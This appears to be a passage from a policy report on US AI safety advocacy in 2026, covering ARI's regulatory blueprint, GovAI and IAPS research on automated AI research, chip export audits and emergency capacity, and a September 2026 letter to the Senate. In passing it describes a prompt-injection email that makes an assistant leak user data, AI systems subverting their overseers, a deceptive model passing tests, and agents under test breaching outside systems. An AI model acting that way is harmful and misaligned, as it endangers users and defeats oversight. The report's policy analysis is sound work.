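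Carson called that preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. It also publicised a letter against the clause from more than 200 state lawmakers in 42 states. MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress* reports that a Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the letter, which warned that companies would use the clause in court against laws it was never meant to cover.

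Other advocates viewed the draft more favorably. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, partly because auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. Illinois's audits check only whether the company follows its own plan. But the draft gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, much longer than New York and Illinois allow. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026) considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

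Transformer also reported the writer Anton Leicht's argument that the draft would at least start building the federal capacity that AI regulation needs, while waiting for a better bill would lose time. This argument is strong if very capable AI is close. But in that case the preemption clause is also more dangerous, because three years without new state laws might include the whole period when such laws could help.

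Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed some of the revisions but objected that state laws would lose force immediately, while the private auditors meant to replace them would take years to establish. The clause overriding state laws no longer had an expiry date. The bill also gave whistleblowers nowhere to report violations. It let developers decide whether the benefits of releasing a dangerous model outweighed the risks, although the government could halt deployment afterwards.

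ARI's version of preemption is much narrower. A company that complied with a federal rule would also satisfy a state rule on the same conduct, but only if the federal rule was at least as protective. For example, meeting a 48-hour federal deadline for reporting incidents would satisfy New York's 72-hour rule, but meeting a 15-day federal deadline would not.

### From voluntary to binding rules

ARI's demands became stricter during 2026, though they had already included some mandatory measures. On its undated priorities page, ARI asks for a voluntary database of AI incidents and mandatory tests of dangerous capabilities.

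On 11 May, ARI asked the Trump administration to require larger developers to pass a review of their models' hacking and weapons abilities before winning government contracts. The Star's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) reported that ARI also wanted CAISI to develop mandatory requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department. Under the contract rule alone, a company that failed the review could still sell its model to other customers. The August blueprint would apply to covered developers whether or not they sold to the government, require them to report incidents, and allow officials to stop a project.

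Events probably contributed to the change. The May letter followed the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco linked the blueprint to security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The government had also started intervening without clear rules. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, in June the administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. These interventions made it less radical than it would have been a year earlier to ask for a legal power to stop a release, with published criteria and review by a judge.

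In September, ARI and other groups asked the White House to publish the framework it was using to test models. At the end of that month, six companies signed voluntary commitments on audits and internal controls. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick with self-regulation. ARI kept pressing for binding disclosure, and in October it released a framework that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

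### What ARI expects

ARI's main policy documents give no date for superintelligence, but in a March 2025 submission to the White House, ARI wrote that AI had advanced "at a breakneck pace" and that the abilities developed during Trump's term would be even greater. On takeoff speed, the blueprint leaves open whether automated research will lead to "runaway acceleration or a stalling loop", and one purpose of the quarterly reports is to help the government find out.

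Judging from the blueprint's timetable, ARI seems to expect ordinary institutions to have time to work. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so a law passed in 2027 would run until 2036. The regulator would revise its standards in cycles, and private auditors would take on work in phases. On Kokotajlo's timeline, the examiners might have only a year of practice before AI research was fully automated. ARI admits that automation could advance faster than the regulator revises its standards, which is why it wants rapid reports and emergency powers.

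Carson publicly compares AI companies with carmakers, banks and drug companies. Regulators of those industries have often learned from failures that society survived, so the comparison fits a future in which AI's first serious accidents are also survivable. But he is making a political argument for regulation, and the comparison shouldn't be read as a forecast.

Justin Bullock, ARI's vice president of policy, has written more directly about scenarios, co-writing the 2024 comparison of governance strategies with Martin and Katzke. ARI's platform matches what they recommended for long timelines. The paper is evidence of Bullock's personal views, not of a forecast shared by the organization.

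Many of ARI's requests don't depend on when or whether superintelligence arrives. Screening DNA orders, for example, would make it harder for terrorists to build a biological weapon in either case.

### Winning votes from both parties

Carson, a former Democratic congressman, also co-founded the political nonprofit Public First Action with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. The nonprofit is tied to three political action committees, one that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats, and one that supports both. Carson leads the one that supports Democrats, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending.

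Public First Action said it had raised $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its rival, Leading the Future, which supports lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million during the year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Both groups planned to support Republican Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, so electing a candidate Public First Action backs doesn't necessarily advance ARI's platform.

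Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to one of the committees, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Public First Action doesn't have to name its other donors. These ties create a possible conflict of interest, because Carson also runs ARI, whose blueprint would regulate Anthropic. Some evidence weighs against favouritism. ARI has accused all three leading developers, including Anthropic, of retreating from or working around their safety commitments, and its spending threshold would exempt Anthropic's smaller competitors.

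ARI's platform is broad partly because its proposals need votes from both parties. Export controls appeal to politicians worried about China, while rules on deepfakes and data on lost jobs appeal to those worried about families and workers. In its September letter to the White House, ARI even supported the goal of keeping America's lead "in the AI race". A senator can support inspections on any of these grounds without believing that AI might cause extinction. It would be much harder to win support for a halt on the same grounds.

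This approach still matters after the Democrats' midterm victory, because Trump can veto a bill and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In September ARI also announced a new arm to lobby in all 50 states, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026), so it can pursue state legislation if Congress does nothing.

### Critics on both sides

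MIRI's case for a halt implies that ARI's plan is too weak, because a deceptive model could pass the government's tests. ARI would also have examiners inspect a company's methods, but that helps only if someone knows which methods work. If nobody did, a strict regulator would have to refuse every plan, which would be something like a pause for American companies, and a more lenient regulator would approve the dangerous model.

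ARI's blueprint also wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Export controls might give the United States more time to respond, but they wouldn't make a Chinese project safe. The blueprint could still be useful to supporters of a treaty, since the United States would need experienced inspectors to implement it.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns in *Center for Technology and Innovation* that government checks before release tend to expand, slow innovation and invite political capture. ARI's main protections against this are the court review, the nine-year limit and the small number of companies covered. These would protect a company fairly well from an official who wants to punish it for political reasons, but less well from a slow agency, because the company might wait months for examiners to settle a dispute over its safeguards.

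Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, uses the patchwork argument in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* to call for a federal law that replaces the state laws. ARI's plan would remove some duplicate paperwork but leave states free to set stricter rules, so companies would not get the single standard that Londono wants. ARI accepts this drawback because states have acted when Congress has not.

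Some allies worry about how much attention preemption gets. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026), a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI, opposes a broad override of state laws but warns that the dispute could prevent any federal legislation from passing. ARI's conditions make that outcome somewhat more likely because they rule out the compromise that some Republicans want most. If Congress passes nothing, the states keep their laws, but CAISI's tests stay voluntary and no federal examiner can enter a laboratory.

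## GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: research-led incremental measures

ARI's blueprint relies on examiners, auditors and quarterly reports. GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) do much of the research on what the examiners should look for and what the reports should contain. Both are think tanks, so they publish their recommendations in research papers and policy memos instead of issuing campaign demands.

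### What counts as a think tank's platform

ControlAI can ask every lawmaker it meets to support the same four measures, but a think tank's researchers work on different topics, write for different readers and sometimes disagree. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI aims to help decision-makers manage the transition to a world with advanced AI by producing analysis and training people. It ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff and hosted 81 fellows that year on three-month placements. Its alumni have gone on to work at organizations including the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

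Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) state in *Frontier AI Regulation* that being listed as an author doesn't mean that a person endorses every claim in the paper, or that the person's employer endorses any of them.

Either institute's platform has to be inferred from recommendations its researchers make repeatedly. By that rule, GovAI's current platform is mainly reporting on how companies use AI internally, plus outside checks on their safety practices. IAPS's platform includes better enforcement of chip export controls and early access to powerful hacking models for defenders. Its emergency plans have a weaker claim to be part of the platform, because most of the detail comes from a single report.

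### Frontier AI Regulation

Anderljung wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023) with many co-authors from GovAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including ARI's Justin Bullock. The paper identifies three problems that ordinary product regulation would handle badly.

One problem is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A language model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with size, but some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, had sometimes improved suddenly. Users also discovered abilities after release. For instance, they found that models solved more problems when asked to reason step by step. Anderljung and colleagues mainly proposed safety standards that experts would keep revising. Developers would test for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders test as well, and repeat the assessment if anyone discovered something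 new.

Developers also struggle to secure a model once people are using it. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant reading it send the attacker the user's private data. No developer can anticipate every such trick, so regulators would need disclosure rules, audits and whistleblowers to keep them informed about what was going wrong.

Finally, a model's abilities can spread beyond its developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A fine can't recover such copies. Under a licensing system, the government could check a developer's security before training began and its safety tests before release. Requiring a license only for release would be too late if thieves copied the model during development.

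Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest AI activities, and only if other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that rules written too early might become outdated, and that the cost of complying could strengthen the largest companies. A regulator without enough experts might also come to depend on the companies it was supposed to supervise.

Much of what the 2023 paper proposed on disclosure is now law in California, New York and Illinois. The case for licensing has also become stronger, since Mythos has the kind of hacking ability that was only anticipated in 2023. But GovAI's main recommendations in 2025 and 2026 don't include a licensing system, so licensing is better treated as an option its researchers have described than as a current demand.

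### Reporting on automated research

GovAI's newer work focuses heavily on AI systems that do AI research inside companies, where outsiders can't observe them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies to track. Governments would set up confidential reporting for some of these, such as how often AI makes high-stakes research decisions, how often AI systems subvert their overseers, and how a company divides its computing power. Another metric is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of staff. If companies objected to revealing their individual figures, governments could collect industry-wide totals.

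The figures are meant to help estimate the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed logs and can help people check their work. It could also widen the gap, because researchers who stop writing code may lose the ability to spot mistakes.

Chan and colleagues think the figures are most useful together. If a company's staff find twice as many errors in AI-written code as they did last quarter, the cause may be worse AI or better reviewing. If the company has also begun letting AI decide which experiments get the most computing power, the errors are more worrying in either case.

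Some companies already publish figures like these. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) points out that such averages can hide lines of research that AI runs entirely. An average of 26 percent could mean that AI leads about a quarter of the tasks in every line of research, or every task in about a quarter of the lines. The paper therefore recommends reporting the level of automation for each type of task and flagging any line of research in which AI leads every task. California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making similar reports mandatory.

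GovAI's Alan Chan also led a broader paper in September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), with co-authors including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It calls on governments to find out how far automation has gone, develop ways to constrain it, and prepare society for rapid change. Besides requiring reports, governments might place independent auditors inside companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants.

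Some of the constraints they suggest go well beyond disclosure. Governments could restrict certain automated research systems to isolated networks, prepare to pause particular workloads in data centres, or limit how much AI's capabilities may increase in a given period. In the imaginary laboratory where AI builds its first successor in month four and its second in month six, a limit of one new generation every six months would delay the second until month ten. Such a limit would be close to the AI Futures Project's slowdown. But Chan, Winter and colleagues only ask governments to consider such limits, and warn that a government could abuse them by slowing every company except a favoured one.

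### Outside checks on companies

GovAI's researchers also recommend outside checks, partly because confidential reports are useful only if they are accurate. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for letting an independent reviewer assess whether a company follows its own safety plan. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

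A compliance review, like the audits in Illinois, checks only whether a company follows its plan. A company that promises to test for hacking ability every six months and does so passes, even if a model could become dangerous between tests. Judging whether the plan is any good would take an adequacy review.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which GovAI researchers co-wrote, explains that publishing more information can't replace auditors because many of the important details are confidential, often for good reason, and only experts can interpret them. This is a fair criticism of laws that rely mainly on public safety plans. But auditing has a weakness too, because the public has to trust conclusions it can't check.

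### Catching a smuggled chip

IAPS concentrates more on what US agencies could do soon, often without a new law, as in its work on chip exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces American export controls with very few people. Grunewald reports in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that BIS has a single export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia and checks about 1,500 shipments or customers a year, although companies export millions of controlled items. Salehi (2026) reports in *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* that the department's own auditors found gaps in how officials check the final destination of restricted goods sent to China.

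Grunewald proposes that buyers of certain exports hire private auditors accredited by BIS. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checks that the auditors could use within about a year.

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. BIS exempts the sale from the usual licence if the company hires an auditor, and BIS approves the auditor's plan. Before shipping, the exporter checks who owns the company and whether its stated use fits its business. Once the chips are running, trusted servers regularly time the chips' replies to confirm roughly where they are. IAPS's *Compute Policy* page describes a design for these location checks that works on existing chips.

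One day 200 of the chips stop responding. The auditor asks for a live video tour, isn't satisfied, and visits the data centre to count the servers and inspect a few at random. If chips are missing, the auditor reports this to BIS, which investigates and, if it confirms a violation, takes enforcement action, such as withdrawing the company's exemption.

Every check in this sequence has a weakness:

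| Check | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership search | Hidden links to a restricted company | Works only before export |
| Comparison of stated use with public records | A use that doesn't fit the buyer's business | Doesn't reveal what the chips compute |
| Timed replies | Chips in the wrong place | Little help during shipping and storage |
| Video tour | Missing servers | The owner could stage it or fake it with AI |
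| On-site inspection | Missing servers | Takes a lot of labour |

**Costs.** Grunewald estimates that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or roughly $3,000 per inspection and $2.50 per chip. Since a million chips cost about $50 billion, inspections would add very little to their price. BIS would need three people for two to five months to start the programme and 6 to 14 people to run it, though Grunewald considers these staffing figures very uncertain.

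Auditors discover smuggling after it happens. If the chance of detection is the same every month, a 95 percent chance over six months means auditors would find half of the diversions within about six weeks. If each smuggled H100 averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for training, 1,000 of them could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, less than half of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3. Auditors would probably discover large thefts sooner, because they would visit large sites more often. Even so, the main benefit of audits is that they would make it harder for smugglers to keep the chips or buy more.

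The buyer pays the auditor, so an auditor with a reputation for leniency might attract more customers. BIS could penalise auditors who failed to carry out their plans, but only if it noticed the failures. ARI's blueprint handles the incentive problem better by paying auditors through a fund that the regulator runs. BIS also has to investigate what the auditors report. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts this would fully close the gap in its resources.

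Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects more broadly that people will get around any single point of control. It says the grey market in chips is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it, and that developers have adapted their algorithms to need fewer chips. Avellar partly agrees, but argues that a check doesn't have to be impossible to evade as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That is a reasonable defence of audits as one layer among several, but it wouldn't be enough for MIRI's treaty, under which a single hidden project could be fatal.

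### Preparing for emergencies

IAPS also wants the US government to be able to bring in AI experts quickly. In *Building AI Surge Capacity*, O'Brien, Williams and colleagues describe seven crises they consider plausible within two to five years. These include AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure, the use of a model to design a biological weapon, and a military AI failure that leads to unintended escalation. In such a crisis, days would matter, but federal hiring typically takes months, and most relevant experts work outside government.

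Their main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps of experts who already have security clearances. They also recommend contracts that agencies sign in advance and activate when needed, faster clearances, and an inventory of each agency's current AI security experts. If hackers used AI to shut down a regional power grid, corps members could start work within days, while a new recruit might still be waiting for clearance when the crisis ended.

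Conflicts of interest would be hard to avoid. If a company's agents caused the crisis, the people who understood them best would probably work for that company. The government would need their knowledge, but relying on them would let the company influence the investigation. The corps would also be of little use if nobody told the government that something had gone wrong. According to War on the Rocks, IAPS's researchers have separately proposed a "federal fusion point for AI risk information" to address that problem.

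### Giving defenders a head start

Some AI models are dangerous if attackers use them but very useful to people who defend computer systems. IAPS's researchers propose "differential access", which means controlling who can use such models so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. Anthropic did something similar through Project Glasswing when it gave selected companies access to Mythos so they could find and fix flaws in widely used software.

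Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, support such programmes but think access alone isn't enough. A hospital can't shut down its systems to install every fix, and it may not have staff who know how to use the model. Mythos also costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. They want the White House to negotiate access for federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure, use AI to repair the government's own software, and develop tools for organisations that can't fix every flaw.

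The head start may be short. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. If a group of hospitals needed nine months to repair its most serious security flaws, and attackers got a comparable model after five, the hospitals would be exposed for four months. They would still be better off than if everyone had received the model on the same day.

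The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that restricting models concentrates power in a few companies and agencies, and may divert money from making computer systems more resilient. The objection about money applies more to the companies' programmes than to IAPS's plan, which is largely about helping defenders repair their systems. The objection about power is harder to answer, because someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and a company outside the programme might have to compete against rivals with much better tools.

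### What the researchers expect

Neither institute has an official forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, and their researchers discuss several kinds of harm. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote at the start of 2026 that the question was no longer whether AI would transform the world but what decision-makers could do about it. GovAI studies job losses and terrorism as well as loss of control over AI. In a GovAI report, Luca Righetti considers what would happen if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack. He estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1 percent, which would add 12,000 expected deaths a year.

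Chan, Winter and colleagues expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think full automation in that period is a serious possibility. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. Their timeline is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's forecasts, but their recommendations are much milder.

They are less certain about takeoff. Better AI provides more and better researchers, but further improvements also become harder to find. Whether progress speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Even after AI has taken over all the research, progress slows if r is below 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. Past data on three areas of AI research suggest values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be improving ten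 times as fast within about a year and a half.

But several bottlenecks might get in the way, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, or training runs that take three months however clever the researchers are. Chan, Winter and colleagues want companies to report on these bottlenecks partly because outsiders don't have the data to measure them. Their request follows from their uncertainty and from a view that the information could arrive in time to be useful, which someone who expected a takeoff of a few months might doubt.

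IAPS's researchers say less about takeoff. The crises that O'Brien and colleagues describe involve attackers or malfunctioning systems and don't require superintelligence. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino expect dangers beyond hacking, including biological ones, and want a response that doesn't focus on a single model. These are individual researchers' views, so they don't show that IAPS as a whole expects slow progress.

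### Measures for many futures

People unsure what will happen have good reason to choose policies that help in many different futures. The Centre for Future Generations does this explicitly for Europe in *AI Preparedness*, which lists actions it considers urgent across different AI futures. One is to hire AI experts into government at close to industry pay. The government is unlikely to regret hiring them, because they could enforce a treaty, investigate a terrorist plot or help officials buy better software.

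The argument depends on how uncertain someone is. Suppose there are three equally likely futures: slow progress, fast progress with easy alignment, and fast progress with hard alignment. Hiring experts is worth 2 points in each. A halt is worth 10 points in the third future, where it prevents a disaster, but -5 in the other two, where it only delays AI's benefits. On average, hiring experts is worth 2 points and a halt is worth 0. If the third future instead has a 50 percent chance, the halt's average rises to 2.5 and it becomes the better choice.

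MIRI's researchers think the third future is likely and would value preventing extinction at far more than 10 points. They can agree with everything IAPS proposes and still think it inadequate, because a policy can help a little in every future without preventing the worst one. Governments could both hire experts and negotiate a halt, but the disagreement matters if doing one makes the other harder.

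### Do small steps keep larger ones possible?

Supporters of incremental measures often argue that such measures keep stronger options open. MIRI, which wants the strongest option, provides some good evidence for this. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks how governments could lose their ability to restrain AI, and recommends that they track chips, develop ways to monitor them, require reports on AI's capabilities and protect whistleblowers. A government needs nearly the same tools to slow AI development as to halt it. Avellar likewise notes that methods for verifying chip exports could help check compliance with future international agreements.

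But some of IAPS's measures would need strengthening first. Barnett wants location checks that are always on, so that a chip works only while its location is verified. Under Avellar's plan, a suspicious reply only prompts an investigation. Barnett would also limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, though they could rent computing power from large data centres instead. Audits confirming that small buyers still have their chips would not stop AI hardware from spreading to thousands of legal owners.

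Differential access fits the claim less well, because it manages a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett argues that governments should prevent anyone from training such models, since nobody knows how to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. A later halt would also be more disruptive with each new group of defenders that relies on these models.

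Even measures that preserve the option can lose their value if they take too long. Barnett cites estimates that training algorithms become between 3 and 60 times as efficient each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, the same training would take about 3,700 chips in three years at the low estimate and less than one at the high estimate. A chip registry completed by then would be very useful in the first case and nearly worthless in the second.

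Critics add that incremental measures take up time that governments could spend on a halt. This objection is fairly weak against most of IAPS's proposals, which agencies can carry out. If Grunewald is right, a few officials could set up export audits in under six months, which would hardly distract anyone from negotiating a treaty. The objection is stronger against large bills that would still let development continue. A federal licensing law, for example, would take far more of Congress's attention.

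The other complaint is that this kind of work makes continued development look legitimate. GovAI advises AI companies on their safety plans, publishes papers with their employees and trains people who go on to work for them. A company that passes a compliance review can tell legislators that independent experts have checked its safety practices, even if the plan they checked was weak. GovAI's annual report lists no AI companies among its main funders, but researchers who need access to companies may still hesitate to criticise them.

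On the other hand, companies were racing to build more capable AI long before anyone offered to review their safety plans, so they would probably continue if GovAI stopped. GovAI's researchers may also influence the companies, which may find it harder to dismiss constraints on automated research as extreme when employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have put their names to a paper recommending that governments prepare them. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. Adequacy reviews would at least reduce the risk that a company gets credit for following a bad plan.

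The most obvious gap in the incremental approach is that it sets no point at which governments would move from watching to acting. Barnett thinks nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so Barnett wants governments to act early. Chan, Winter and colleagues agree that preparations have to come first, but they don't specify a level of automation that should trigger limits on development. A government could follow their advice on reporting, see the share of research led by AI rise from 26 percent to 90 percent, and still have no agreed point for intervening.

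## The September 2026 letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the leaders of the US Senate about the AI law that senators were negotiating. ARI (2026) published the letter. Some of the signatories want to ban superintelligence and others mainly want federal inspectors, but they agreed on three demands. They wanted the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. They wanted independent evaluators to examine advanced models and how companies develop them. They also wanted federal rules to be a minimum, so that states could keep or pass stricter laws.

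The signatories call these demands the minimum they expect from any federal law. They think whistleblower protections and safety rules for children's chatbots also deserve attention, but don't include them in that minimum.

They want more examination of models "before they are deployed, both internally and externally". This most likely means that evaluators should see a model before the company's own staff start using it, and again before customers do. It could also mean that both insiders and outsiders should examine the model before release. The difference matters because some of the incidents that prompted the letter involved unreleased models.

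### The incidents behind the letter

The signatories cite a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and several whistleblower accounts, without naming any. The best-known incident is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which began with an OpenAI test, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the test "reckless", as he did OpenAI's reported failure to take protective measures once it discovered the problem. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI companies disclosed further cases in September in which agents under test had breached outside systems, including government websites.

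The whistleblowers probably include Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic early that month and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI voiced existential concerns around the same time, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The break-ins are good evidence that companies can lose control of their agents. Coxon's warning is a forecast. Outsiders can't easily judge it because the company controls most of the relevant evidence, which is an argument for independent evaluation.

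Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower development in September, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume at any time, so the signatories want binding rules as well.

### Who signed

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Future of Life Institute signed as organizations. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their organizations. Other signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and the Alliance for Secure AI.

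PauseAI, ControlAI, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy did not sign the letter. This doesn't show that they disagree with it, since an organization may not have received the text in time or may not sign joint letters. GovAI's researchers have also recommended outside audits, and ControlAI's licensing plan would need binding standards. PauseAI might worry that a law regulating frontier training would make such training look acceptable, but Bourgon and the Future of Life Institute, who could have had the same worry, signed.

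### How far the signatories had moved

| Signatory | Earlier position | The letter by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | March 2025: chip controls and stronger reporting by developers | Much stricter for American developers |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Undated priorities: a permanent testing office and some mandatory tests | Stricter, and close to its August 2026 blueprint |
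| Encode | 2025: audits, whistleblower protection and no moratorium on state laws | Somewhat stricter |
| Future of Life Institute | October 2025: a ban on superintelligence | Much milder |
| Malo Bourgon | MIRI in 2025: an international halt | Much milder |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project in 2025: support for California's disclosure law | Stricter than that law, but milder than Plan A |

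The Action Fund's signature is the most surprising, because the letter goes beyond the group's published priorities, which still don't include audits of developers or binding standards for how they build models. But the group had gone at least as far in 2024, when it co-sponsored SB 1047, so signing the letter looks more like a return to an earlier position than a new one.

Encode, too, has wanted audits since SB 1047, and its position changed mainly on federal preemption of state laws. It had seemed willing to give up some state laws in exchange for a strong federal standard. The letter's terms would let states add rules no matter how strong the federal standard was.

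The Future of Life Institute kept its proposed ban when it signed the letter. It called for limits on recursive self-improvement the same month, and an organization can ask for a minimum while wanting much more. Of the four organizations, only Americans for Responsible Innovation clearly moved its published platform closer to the letter. The other three could all accept the letter's text, which is easier than agreeing on a platform.

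### The Senate negotiations

The signatories were trying to influence talks between Senators John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. LaCasse cites people close to the talks who said that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cites aides who said that the bill builds on one by Thune and Klobuchar that a committee approved in the previous Congress. The resignation probably gave new urgency to work that had already started.

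The reported terms included a "duty of care", as well as the override of state laws and the power to block some releases. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

How strict a duty of care is depends on who decides what is reasonable. If every leading company tests its new agents for one week, each of them can argue that one week is reasonable, but they all fall short if the government sets a standard of six weeks. The letter's first demand would have the government decide. OpenAI also wanted mandatory federal requirements, but its strategy included "industry-led standards". Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress could write some of them into law.

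According to Stan, the negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said his work on the bill dealt with catastrophic biological and nuclear threats. A law limited to those threats would do little about agents that escape their developer's control, which was the signatories' most immediate concern.

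The signatories didn't explicitly ask for the power to block a release. It would be a strong power, but it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which started with a test inside OpenAI. An evaluation before internal use might have caught the problem, but the evaluators would still need a secure place to work, because some of the summer's agents escaped during testing.

**State laws.** The reported draft conflicts most directly with the letter's third demand. On 9 September California enacted two more AI safety laws. One requires a state agency to designate, by January 2028, independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The other creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029. If Congress overrode these laws in 2027, California would lose its independent assessments before they had properly begun.

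Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a separate bill that comes closer to the letter's second demand. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of incidents such as loss of control. They urged congressional leaders to hold a vote, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley thought the administration was already doing some of this informally and wanted to make sure it continued. Testing by a government department would satisfy the signatories' wish for evaluators who don't answer to the companies, but it would not by itself set a standard for models to meet.

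### What happened to the bills

The negotiators didn't reach a deal before the midterm elections. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September, and that Cruz said his committee could not take up a bill until the "lame duck" session after the elections. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was still waiting for a vote in the middle of that month. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it will need to be reintroduced if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January.

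The elections made a law more likely, but it would still need Republican votes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. A veto is also a real possibility, because President Trump has called the danger of AI taking over the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives, so 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives would have to join the Democrats.

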